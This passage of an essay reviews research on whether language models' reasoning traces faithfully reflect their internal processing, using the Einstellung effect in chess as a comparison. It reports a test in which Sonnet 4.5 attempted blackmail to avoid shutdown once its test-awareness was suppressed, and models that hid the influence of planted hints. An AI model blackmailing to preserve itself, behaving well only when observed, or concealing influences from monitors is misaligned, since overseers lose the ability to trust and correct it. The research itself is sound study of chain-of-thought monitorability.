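This gives stronger evidence about the process than the other tests do, but it covers few cases. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose which successes to present. The replacement model is also imperfect, so a calculation that doesn't appear on the map may still have happened. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can show that the model used the user's suggestion, but not why it attended to it.

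Chen, Plaat and van Stein used features to test whether step-by-step prompting changes a model's internal processing in a useful way. They ran two small models on school maths problems with and without such prompting, then copied a few features from the step-by-step run into the other run. This made the correct answer more likely in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. So in the larger model, step-by-step prompting seems to have changed more than the style of the text. But this doesn't show that any particular sentence in the trace was useful.

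### Reading what the model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues use the Jacobian lens, a method that turns a model's activations into a ranked list of words. The list is meant to show what the model could readily say at that moment, whether or not it goes on to say it.

To build the lens, they measure how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's later output, and average this over a thousand prompts. In their notation, the result for layer ℓ is

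J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, h_final,t′ is the activation at the last layer for the same or a later token, and E means the average over tokens and prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ gives an estimate of its usual effect on the model's output, which the researchers convert into a score for each word. The averaging matters because it picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say, rather than what it happens to do in one prompt.

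When a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the word "spider" appears in the readout, although it isn't in the prompt or the answer. Replacing the "spider" component with the one for "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6. In 50 questions that also required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

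In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest word components at each token, across a range of layers, while Sonnet 4.5 solved school maths problems. This hurt the model's performance much more when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its steps. They suggest that a model can write down intermediate results instead of holding them internally. This fits the idea that traces help models solve problems, but it doesn't show that any given trace fully describes how the model reached its answer.

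The lens can also detect something that affects both the trace and the model's behaviour. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appear in the readout. When the researchers suppressed these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs.

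This shows that recognising the test was one reason the model behaved well, but not whether the model had to write that recognition down for it to have this effect. Suppressing the words changed both the internal state and the trace, so either could have caused the change in behaviour. To separate their effects, you could keep the internal change but restore the original sentences about the test.

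A word can also appear in the readout without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout about as often in both kinds of task, so seeing the word there wasn't enough to tell whether the model was using it.

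A word's absence from the readout is also hard to interpret. The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, and some readouts make no sense to the researchers. The model also does a lot of processing that the lens doesn't capture. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, although no character counts appeared in the readout. The counts appeared when the researchers asked for them.

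Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, but it has had some outside scrutiny. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They wrote after several exchanges with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, and say that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model.

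The lens has some of the same problems as gaze, since a word in the readout may play no part in the decision, just as a square a player looks at may not. But researchers can test whether the word matters by swapping or suppressing it in the model. If a trace describes another answer as under consideration, finding that answer in the readout would be weak evidence that it is. It would be stronger evidence if strengthening or suppressing that answer in the model changed the final answer.

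## Do models keep to a first answer while writing about alternatives?

On maths problems, reasoning models seldom change an answer once they have written it down, although they often check it or try another method. When they do change it, the new answer tends to be better. On easy multiple-choice questions, researchers can often predict a model's final answer from its activations before the answer is apparent in the trace. On hard questions, these predictions start out little better than guesses and improve as the trace goes on, so the written reasoning probably matters more there.

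The chess players stuck with a familiar solution but said they were looking for another. Researchers have mostly tested models for these two behaviors separately.

### Familiar problems with one condition changed

To test for the first, you can change a well-known problem so that its usual solution no longer works. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, assembled 164 such problems. About half are maths problems from AIME, an American school competition, and the hardest level of the MATH500 set. The rest are variations on ten classic puzzles. The puzzle behind the Fibonacci numbers, for example, is to work out how fast a pair of rabbits will multiply. In one altered version the pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, concluded that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and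 went back to the Fibonacci solution.

Four of the models can answer either with or without a long reasoning trace. The table gives their accuracy in each mode.

| Model | Puzzles, without / with trace | Altered AIME, without / with trace | Altered MATH500, without / with trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% / 37% | 43% / 30% | 47% / 31% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% / 38% | 43% / 21% | 54% / 23% |
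| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% / 66% | 52% / 46% | 50% / 48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% / 53% | 51% / 47% | 36% / 32% |

None of the four did better with a trace. The two Qwen3 models did much worse, and so did Claude on the puzzles. The other differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Misreading the problem doesn't seem to explain this. Jang and colleagues had another model judge whether the opening of each response reflected the changed condition. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B's openings reflected it in 96% of responses with a trace and 84% without one, yet the model got far fewer answers right with the trace.

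They also cut off Qwen3-32B's traces at fixed lengths and made the model answer. The next table compares the 34 altered AIME problems with the originals.

| Length of trace | Altered problems | Original problems |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 tokens | 51% | 29% |
| Up to 6,000 tokens | 40% | 50% |
| Up to 10,000 tokens | 36% | 57% |
| No added limit | 30% | 73% |

Longer traces helped with the original problems and hurt with the altered ones. Each figure could be off by about seven points because there are so few problems, but the altered MATH500 problems show the same trend.

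This differs from early commitment, in which a model's answer is already fixed while it still writes as if the question were open. If Qwen3-32B had been committed to the familiar solution from the start, cutting its trace short wouldn't have helped. It seems more likely that the model could often have answered correctly earlier in the trace, but then reasoned its way back to the familiar solution. Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of the traces with worked solutions to the original and altered problems. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the trace went on.

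Some of the errors might come from the problems themselves. One language model proposed the altered conditions, another filtered them, and a person checked the result. If some of the official answers rest on the most obvious reading and leave out a complication, a model that thinks for longer will lose marks when it accounts for that complication. Models also sometimes treated a strange condition as a typo, which can be reasonable. But when the researchers added instructions to take the problem as written, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose only to between 36% and 43%.

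The familiar solution fails in all these problems (as it does in the one-solution versions of the jug and chess problems), so they can't show whether a model with a working solution would miss a better one, as the chess players did.

Two other studies explicitly test models for the Einstellung effect. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023), by Saeid Alavi Naeini and colleagues, uses 618 puzzles from the quiz show *Only Connect*. Each puzzle has 16 clues to sort into four groups of four, and some clues seem to belong to more than one group. The models tested are now several generations old, so the study's conclusion may not apply to current ones.

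*MedEinst* (2026) tests for the effect in medical diagnosis, where it means settling on the statistically likely disease when details of the case point to another. GPT-5 was among the most capable models tested but still had very high bias rates, so general ability doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the effect. Results varied by disease, and with influenza some models reasoned past the misleading details. A system that has to audit the evidence before it answers did far better, even though it was built on the much smaller Qwen3-32B. That's encouraging, but the same researchers designed both the system and the test. GPT-5 also dates from August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

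### What happens after the first answer

The chess experts said they were searching for alternatives while their eyes stayed on a familiar plan. The simplest way to look for something similar in a model is to find the first answer in its trace and see whether the rest of the trace changes it. Kang, Deng and colleagues did this in *First Try Matters* (2025) for eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, with 3,427 traces per model. They used a language model to find every line that gave a possible answer, and called the text between each possible answer and the next a reflection.

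More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures make reflection look less useful than it is. Most first answers were already right, so there was nothing to correct. A trace that gives its answer seven times also adds six reflections to the count, even if the first of them fixed the only mistake. The share of wrong first answers that the model later fixed is more informative. The table gives this share for Qwen3-8B, allowing for right answers that the model changed to wrong ones.

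| Problems | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of errors fixed | Answers written per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% | 6.9 |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% | 5.8 |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% | 6.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% | 4.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% | 3.7 |

On MATH500, the easiest set, reflection removed about two thirds of Qwen3-8B's errors. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 also cut its error rate there by two thirds, from 4.8% to 1.6%. On the two AIME sets, Qwen3-8B fixed very few of its mistakes. It also wrote fewer answers per trace on those problems, so it rechecked most on the problems it was least likely to get wrong.

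The first column may be too low, though. People who checked a sample of the extracted answers judged about 6% to be faulty. If the extractor misreads a correct first answer, the trace will appear to contain a correction, and a few such errors could produce much of a five-point gain.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect the first answer as Qwen3-8B was writing, and stopped the reasoning there. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and on AIME 2025 it fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. Some of the drop may come from false detections that stopped the model too early. Still, the text after the first answer seems to raise accuracy by a few points, including on hard problems.

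Kang and colleagues' definition of reflection also leaves out any searching that happens before the first answer. On hard problems the first answer comes later, and a model may have tried and dropped several methods by then.

Models may write so many checks because they learned to from their training examples. Kang and colleagues trained two models on traces cut off at different points, from just after the first answer to just after the sixth. Models trained on the longest traces scored about four points higher than those trained on the shortest, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from better correction. Training on traces that contained real corrections didn't make the models better at correcting themselves either. So checks in the training data can improve a model even if the checks it writes do little to help with the problem it is working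 on.

*The First Impression Problem* (2025) proposes another cause of the extra reflection, the model's initial internal guess. But its method defines the first answer as the earliest passage that contains the *final* answer. A wrong answer that the model later abandons doesn't count as its first, so the method can't count corrections.

### Does a written check affect the answer?

A check that leaves the answer alone may still have mattered, because the model might have changed its answer if the check had failed. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, test this by altering individual steps. They add or subtract up to 3 from the numbers in a step, make the model answer immediately, and see how much the probability of its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

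- N = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)
- S = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)
- score = (|N| + |S|) / 2

N measures whether the model needs the step, and S measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the rest of the reasoning is unreliable. Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.99 to 0.98 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.40 to 0.10 when they aren't. Then N is 0.01, S is 0.30 and the score is 0.155. A test using only N would miss most of the step's influence.

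Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has minimal effect on the answer, which in their main results means a score of 0.005 or less. On a standard set of maths problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 (around a trillion parameters) and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B were decorative by this measure. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one trace, the model worked out that 20% of 50% of 80 is 8 and said it would verify this another way. It started by multiplying the percentages together, but the verification scored below 0.005 and so counted as decorative.

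Two further results suggest that the score measures something real. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The researchers also looked at cases where a trace contained errors followed by a correct check, but the model didn't use the check and answered wrongly. Adding a particular pattern to the model's activations while it processed the check led it to the right answer in up to 51% of these cases, so the checks contained information that the model needed but hadn't used.

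But the test probably undervalues checks. If you had worked out an answer carefully and then found a garbled number in your check, you would probably go back over both. The model has to answer at once, so it can't do that, and it may keep its original answer just because most of the trace still supports it. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as approximate and best suited to maths.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) let the model continue instead. For each sentence in a trace, they had it write the rest 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. They compared the answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a sentence with a different meaning. The more the two sets of answers differ, the more important the sentence is.

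By this measure, the most important sentences set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those in which the model went back on something it had written. Calculations mattered less, but they ranked highest when the researchers made the model answer immediately. Both results make sense if a plan determines which calculations follow. The plan doesn't contain the answer, so it affects the answer only if the model has time to carry it out.

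This is good evidence that written doubt can change an answer, but it comes from favourable cases. Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter model, on ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They also left out the rest of each trace after the point where more than 98% of continuations reached the same answer. Doubts expressed after the model's answer had settled would mostly fall in the omitted part.

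### Reading the answer from the activations

To find out when an answer becomes settled, researchers can use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict which of four options a model would eventually choose. Each probe draws on the activations for all the text so far, and the training used traces cut off at random points so that it would work at any stage. (Probes that used only one token's activations did little better than chance.)

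The researchers compared the probes with two other ways of predicting the final choice from an unfinished trace. In one, they made the model answer immediately. In the other, they used a second language model to read the trace and identify which option, if any, the first model had settled on. If a probe can predict the choice much earlier than the second model can, the first model has information about its answer that the trace hasn't yet revealed.

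The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. On MMLU-Redux, the easier set, the probe and the immediate answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together.

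Boppana and colleagues summarise this by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise during a trace. A gap of zero means they rise at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the difference between easy and hard questions was much less clear.

Difficulty also depends on the model, as it did on the player in chess. Boppana and colleagues tested smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 on the easier set. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, predictions of its answer started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace.

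Some of the gap on easy questions is unavoidable, because a reader will reasonably say there is no answer until the trace gives one. But a model that was nearly certain could begin by writing that the answer is probably B, and then check it. In one of DeepSeek-R1's traces, about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence in one option was over 90% before the trace began, and it stayed the same while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

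That trace looks a lot like the chess players' behaviour, and the pattern is fairly common. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on the easier questions, the probe started at 90% confidence or more and never fell below it. Those traces still contained written reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking, at about 20 per 1,000 steps, compared with 45 per 1,000 in the other traces. So they are more common when the probe is less confident, which counts against their being just for show. But the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction is too strong for a ratio of about two to one.

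It's unclear whether written doubts cause the shifts or follow them. On the easier questions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote reconsiderations twice as often just after a shift as at other times. GPT-OSS tended to write its doubts before a shift. The results changed substantially when the researchers altered the size of the window or the definition of a shift.

### Why a predictable answer may not be final

A probe's prediction is a forecast of the model's answer, which can still change. Similarly, a friend who knows your habits may be able to predict your order before you open the menu, but you could choose something else once you read it. Boppana and colleagues' probes are well calibrated, so predictions made with 90% confidence should be wrong about one time in ten.

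This happened in another DeepSeek-R1 trace. The question asked what a line of Python 2 code would print in Python 3. After the model had considered each option, the probe predicted, with 90% confidence, the answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38 the model considered the differences between the versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed too. Someone who relied only on the 90% reading would have mistaken the rest of the trace for a performance.

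The 215 confident traces can't show whether models keep to a first answer while writing about alternatives, because the researchers selected only traces in which confidence never dropped. They would have excluded any trace in which the model considered an objection and changed its answer. In some of the remaining traces, the model may have really checked its answer and found nothing wrong.

Stopping a model early helps show how much the remaining text improves its answers. On the easier questions, Boppana and colleagues took the probe's prediction as soon as it reached 95% confidence. This kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On the harder questions, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and used half the tokens. So even on hard questions, a model can write a lot after its answer has become predictable, though the remaining text still corrects some mistakes.

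Rerunning the rest of the trace many times is a stricter test of early commitment than a probe or an immediate answer. If nearly all of the continuations end in the same answer, it's reasonable to call that answer fixed. Bogdan and colleagues set the threshold at 98%, but 100 reruns per sentence take too much compute for very large models with long traces.

### A corrected answer, step by step

One of Bogdan and colleagues' traces shows how much the choice of measure matters. The problem is to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first multiplies the five base-16 digits by four binary digits each, which gives 20. It then checks this by converting the number to decimal, getting 419,430, and calculates that this needs 19 binary digits. Because the two results conflict, it rechecks its arithmetic, then works out that the first 6 is 0110 in binary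 and that the leading zero doesn't count. Its final answer, 19, is correct.

In the table, "measured" marks what Bogdan and colleagues report. The other entries are what you would expect from the way each measure works.

| Measure | First answer, 20 (sentences 6–12) | Starts the conversion (sentence 13) | Second answer, 19 (sentences 34–41) | Checks and explains (sentences 42–66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
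| Rerunning the rest | Chance of reaching 19 falls (measured) | Chance of reaching 19 jumps (measured) | 19 very likely | 19 nearly certain |
| Immediate answer | Probably 20 | Still wrong (measured) | 19 | 19 |
| Kang and colleagues' count | Wrong first answer | No new answer | A correction | Confirmations |
| Zhao and colleagues' score | Low | Low | High | Mostly low |
| Probe | Could show 20 | Could still show 20 | 19 | 19 |

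Only the reruns show that sentence 13 is the turning point. By then the model has started a better method but has no result yet, so it gives the wrong answer if made to answer immediately. Zhao and colleagues' score also relies on immediate answers, so it would probably class the most important sentence in the trace as decorative. A probe that showed 20 with high confidence would have correctly identified the answer the model was inclined to give, but the model ended up giving a different one.

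Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to individual sentences to see which later sentences depended on each one. Blocking sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck its answer, strongly affected sentence 43, where it notices the conflict, and sentence 66, where it explains the mistake.

By comparison, in a trace from Zhao and colleagues, the model has to find the side of an octagon cut from a square. It gets 4.14 inches, writes "Wait", recalculates more precisely and gets 4.14 again. Every step of the check scores below 0.005. You couldn't tell this "wait" from one that leads to a correction by its wording. But the model's first answer was right, so even a careful check would have left it unchanged. To find out whether the model was really checking, you would have to put a mistake in the first calculation and let the model continue from there.

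## How far does the comparison between players and models hold?

The chess result is a good reason to check whether a model is searching when its trace describes a search. It is much less useful for estimating how often such descriptions are wrong, because a model's writing can be part of its reasoning.

The argument from players to models goes roughly like this:

1. People can sincerely report that they are searching for a better solution while a plan they already know holds their attention.
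2. Training on successful solutions gives models quick responses to familiar patterns, much as years of play do for chess experts.
3. Models learn to write sentences that describe a search, whether or not they are carrying one out.
4. So a trace that describes a search is weak evidence that one took place.

The chess experiment supports only the claim about people, and not conclusively, because the players may really have been searching among variations of the smothered mate. One clear mismatch between what people say they are doing and what they do would be enough for the argument, but it wouldn't show how common such mismatches are in models.

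Jang and colleagues' altered puzzles give direct evidence that models fall back on familiar patterns. But writing out their reasoning seems to have led some models to the familiar solution, whereas the chess players noticed the smothered mate before they looked for anything else.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the trace as a form of working memory. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upwards through the stack. In a hypothetical model with 60 layers, later tokens can use an intermediate result from layer 50 only in their own top ten layers, which leaves few steps for working with it. If the model writes the result down, the written word enters at the bottom, and all 60 layers can use it. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps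 than the layers can perform therefore has to pass through the text.

The biggest problem for the comparison is that a model sometimes needs its trace to reach an answer, while a player can work out a five-move mate in silence and then talk about it. A model's layers limit how many steps it can do without writing something down, so on hard problems the trace is part of the reasoning.

On easier problems, models may tend to write out their reasoning without needing to. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity from necessity and warn that further training could remove it.

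Scott Emmons and colleagues tested the difference in 2025 by planting two kinds of hint in science questions. Simple hints stated a wrong answer in the text around the question, while complex hints gave a rule from which the model had to calculate it. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) report in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* that Gemini models often followed the simple hints without mentioning them but seldom followed the complex ones. When the models did follow a complex hint, they often wrote out the calculation.

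Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test on eleven models from six families, giving each model 60 questions it could already answer. They measured how often a model followed a hint to a wrong answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points for simple hints and was close to zero in most models for complex ones. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it almost always acknowledged them.

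This is good evidence that it is harder for models to hide an influence when using it takes a lot of work. But the experiment can't show why they followed complex hints less often. Some may have been unable to work out the hint, and others may have been less inclined to follow it once they had to reason about it openly.

You also can't tell from the problem alone whether a model needs its trace. When the hint required multiplying large numbers, writing out the steps raised GPT-5.5's accuracy at working out the hint by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. Models often wrote out their reasoning even when they didn't need to.

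Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured the effect of the written steps more directly. They took problems that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had solved. In the model's trace for each problem, they changed one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. The model then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on exam questions in many subjects, and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems. Its original accuracy on these sets was 87%, 75% and 58%, so the written steps mattered more on problems that were harder for it.

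Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the explained difference to the task and almost none to the kind of change they made. The second claim looks too strong, because on multistep arithmetic, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while inserting misleading text did so less than 25% of the time. Their models also had at most 9 billion parameters, and the changed steps led to fewer errors in the one trained specifically for reasoning.

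It's unclear how often the model ignored the changed step. Jia and Mu had another language model classify each recovery as a silent bypass or a correction, and the share classified as bypasses ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded its instructions.

### Needing the trace is not enough

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found, in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, that a trace can leave out something that matters even when the model needs the trace. One of their tasks was to diagnose patients from symptoms, laboratory results and characteristics such as age and sex. They counted a trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without one.

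To see whether a fact about the patient mattered, they compared how often the model gave the right diagnosis with that fact in the prompt (*p*₁) and without it (*p*₀). At least this share of the right answers must owe something to the fact:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

With made-up rates of 50% and 40%, the share would be 20%. In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers that needed a trace, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

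Bürger and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. The model might, for example, need its trace to convert laboratory results into familiar units, and then take the patient's age into account in a single pass through its layers. Or the fact might slightly bias many of the written steps without appearing in any of them.

If a familiar solution affects a model's search, it could well do so by biasing many steps, so that the model keeps trying variations of one method. Every line of the trace could then be accurate and necessary for reaching the answer, without the trace showing why the search stayed so narrow. This would be closer to what Bilalić and colleagues propose for the chess players than a trace with no effect on the answer would be.

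The omissions in the medical task may not be a serious failing, since a doctor explaining a diagnosis might also leave out that the patient's sex made it more likely. The method also can't identify which individual answers the patient's sex influenced. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to be more informative when a model needs many consecutive steps to process the influence. The complex hints probably required this, which may be why the results were so much better with them.

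How much a model needs to write out its reasoning also depends on its design. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped Transformers, which can reuse layers to do more computation before writing the next word. Several safety experts told the magazine they were worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

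### Where the description of a search comes from

When a chess player says "I'm looking for something shorter", the obvious explanation is that they want a shorter solution. A model might write the same sentence because people often write it at that point in a solution, or because during training, traces containing it tended to end in correct answers.

Korbak and colleagues describe two kinds of training that shape traces. Models first learn from huge amounts of human text, which gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do. Developers then reward them for right answers. If the reward depends only on the answer, training doesn't directly push the model to make its trace look good, so the trace is more trustworthy than text rewarded for sounding careful. But training also doesn't push the model to keep the trace readable. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026)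 argues on theoretical grounds that written steps can improve accuracy even if people can't understand them.

Dhoot and colleagues studied how training affected one family of models, OLMo-3, whose developers have published versions from several stages. After training on example answers, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that a planted hint disagreed, and wrote that it was going with the hint anyway. After the next stage, which used pairs of better and worse answers, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct a justification and present the hinted answer as its own conclusion. The study covered only one family and 100 questions, but it shows that training can change how openly a trace describes an influence.

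It's also unclear what it would mean for a model to believe that it is searching. A player has a view of what they are doing, which may be mistaken, so we can ask whether they were sincere. When a model writes that it is searching, it may have nothing comparable beyond that sentence and the processing that produced it. The sentence may also work more like an instruction than a report, since the model goes on to write whatever is likely to follow it. In Bogdan and colleagues' experiments, sentences that set out a plan had some of the largest effects on the final answer.

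We can test the claim without settling this. We can check whether the trace goes on to try a different method, whether the model's activations contain information about that method, and whether the method could still change the answer.

This suggests a narrower conclusion than the original argument. When a model could have answered without a trace, its writing that it is searching is weak evidence that it is. If the model needs the trace and works through a different method in it, that is much better evidence of a search, although the trace may still omit what made the model try that method.

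Even this narrower conclusion matters in practice. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and Arcuschin (2026) examined 1,000 recent papers on reasoning traces and found that about 22% relied on the trace to explain what the model did. They recommend testing separately whether a trace explains what the model did, while continuing to use traces for communication and monitoring.

### Chess networks that look ahead without writing

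The opposite mismatch is also possible, because a network can look ahead without describing anything. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone. The network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position after a single pass through 15 layers.

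The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether it used information about later moves. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives mate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of what follows, information stored at h4 should matter before the rook has moved. The researchers found three kinds of evidence for this:

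- They made a small change to each position, ran the network on both versions, and copied the activations for one square from the changed version into the original. Doing this for the square of the player's next move reduced the chance of the right first move by an amount equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. The most important of the other squares typically had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a drop to about 37%.
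- One attention head often carried information from the square of that later move to the square of the first. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting a single one of its weights to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%.
- A probe predicted the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

Together, these results are strong evidence that the network sometimes looks ahead. But Jenner and colleagues kept only 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, choosing ones that the network solved and a weaker network didn't, so look-ahead may be less common in ordinary positions. They also studied only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives.

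Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used 609 puzzles to study alternative lines. When he disrupted information about the squares needed for one line, the network often switched to the other. This is fairly close to a two-solution problem, and suggests that the network had considered both lines without producing any text about them. Cruz's probe also detected moves up to the player's fourth, but was much less accurate for distant moves, which would make sense if 15 layers leave room for only a short look-ahead.

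A network can also find the right move and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, checked which move Leela's network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output didn't. In 68% of them, the network switched to a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check. When the researchers reduced the weight the network gave to threats from the opponent, it solved 72% of these puzzles. So its preference for safe moves seems to have been a major cause of the errors.

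Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a similar case in a newer Leela network. White could give mate in one, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. They traced this to the network putting too much weight on defence around one of White's pawns. They also found that the network evaluated different candidate moves largely in parallel, whereas people usually describe a search as trying one idea after another.

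These errors support the claim that training can give a network habits strong enough to block a better solution. But the network had found the better move and then rejected it, while the chess players' shock suggests that they never noticed theirs.

A third kind of error looks even more like the players' mistake. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict how Stockfish, a chess program that searches through moves, would evaluate a position. Their largest network does no explicit search, but reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast online games. In one game, a smaller version could have forced mate in three moves but played a mate in five instead.

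The Candidate Masters made the same choice, but the explanation here is much simpler. The researchers gave every forced mate the same value in training, a 100% chance of winning, so training did not favor the shorter one. A language model that gets the same reward for any correct solution could behave the same way without the familiar solution having captured its attention.

A network trained to imitate search may learn to do something like it. Leela's developers trained its network to match the results of search too, and it seems to have learned some look-ahead as a result. Jenner and colleagues caution against drawing immediate conclusions about language models from chess. Still, a model that writes down one solution and stops may have compared it with others internally, so a trace that mentions no alternatives isn't good evidence that the model considered none.

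### A matched test for language models

The most direct way to test the comparison would be to give a language model matched problems like the ones the chess players saw. The test could work like this:

1. Write three versions of each problem: a two-solution problem, a one-solution problem in which only the optimal solution works, and a control in which only the familiar solution works. Luchins's jugs could be a template, but the problems would have to be hard enough for the model to miss some optimal solutions. Jenner and colleagues made their altered positions by generating many small changes and keeping the useful ones, which could also work here.
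2. Ask for the shortest solution and make clear that longer ones score lower. Start a new session for every problem, so that nothing carries over.
3. Record the trace. Mark where the familiar solution first appears, whether the model then announces a search, and which other methods it tries.
4. Train a probe on separate problems to detect the first step of the optimal solution, and apply it after every sentence. The control shows how often the probe gives a false alarm.
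5. Record the answer. Then rerun the problem with a change, such as inserting the first step of the optimal solution into the trace, to see whether the answer changes.

The table shows what you would expect to see in failed attempts at the two-solution problem.

| Hypothesis | Trace after the familiar solution | Probe for the optimal solution | Change most likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model describes a search but doesn't carry one out | Announces a search, then repeats or checks the familiar solution | Near the false-alarm rate | Making it try another method before answering |
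| The familiar solution steers a real search | Tries variations of the familiar solution | Near the false-alarm rate | Inserting the first step of the optimal solution |
| The search is broad but unsuccessful | Tries clearly different methods | Usually low, perhaps with brief rises | Allowing a longer search |
| The model finds the optimal solution and then drops it, as Leela does | May never mention it | Rises, then falls | Weakening the preference for the familiar solution in its activations |
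| The model doesn't care which solution is shorter | Stops early, or mentions both | May stay high | Training it to prefer shorter solutions |

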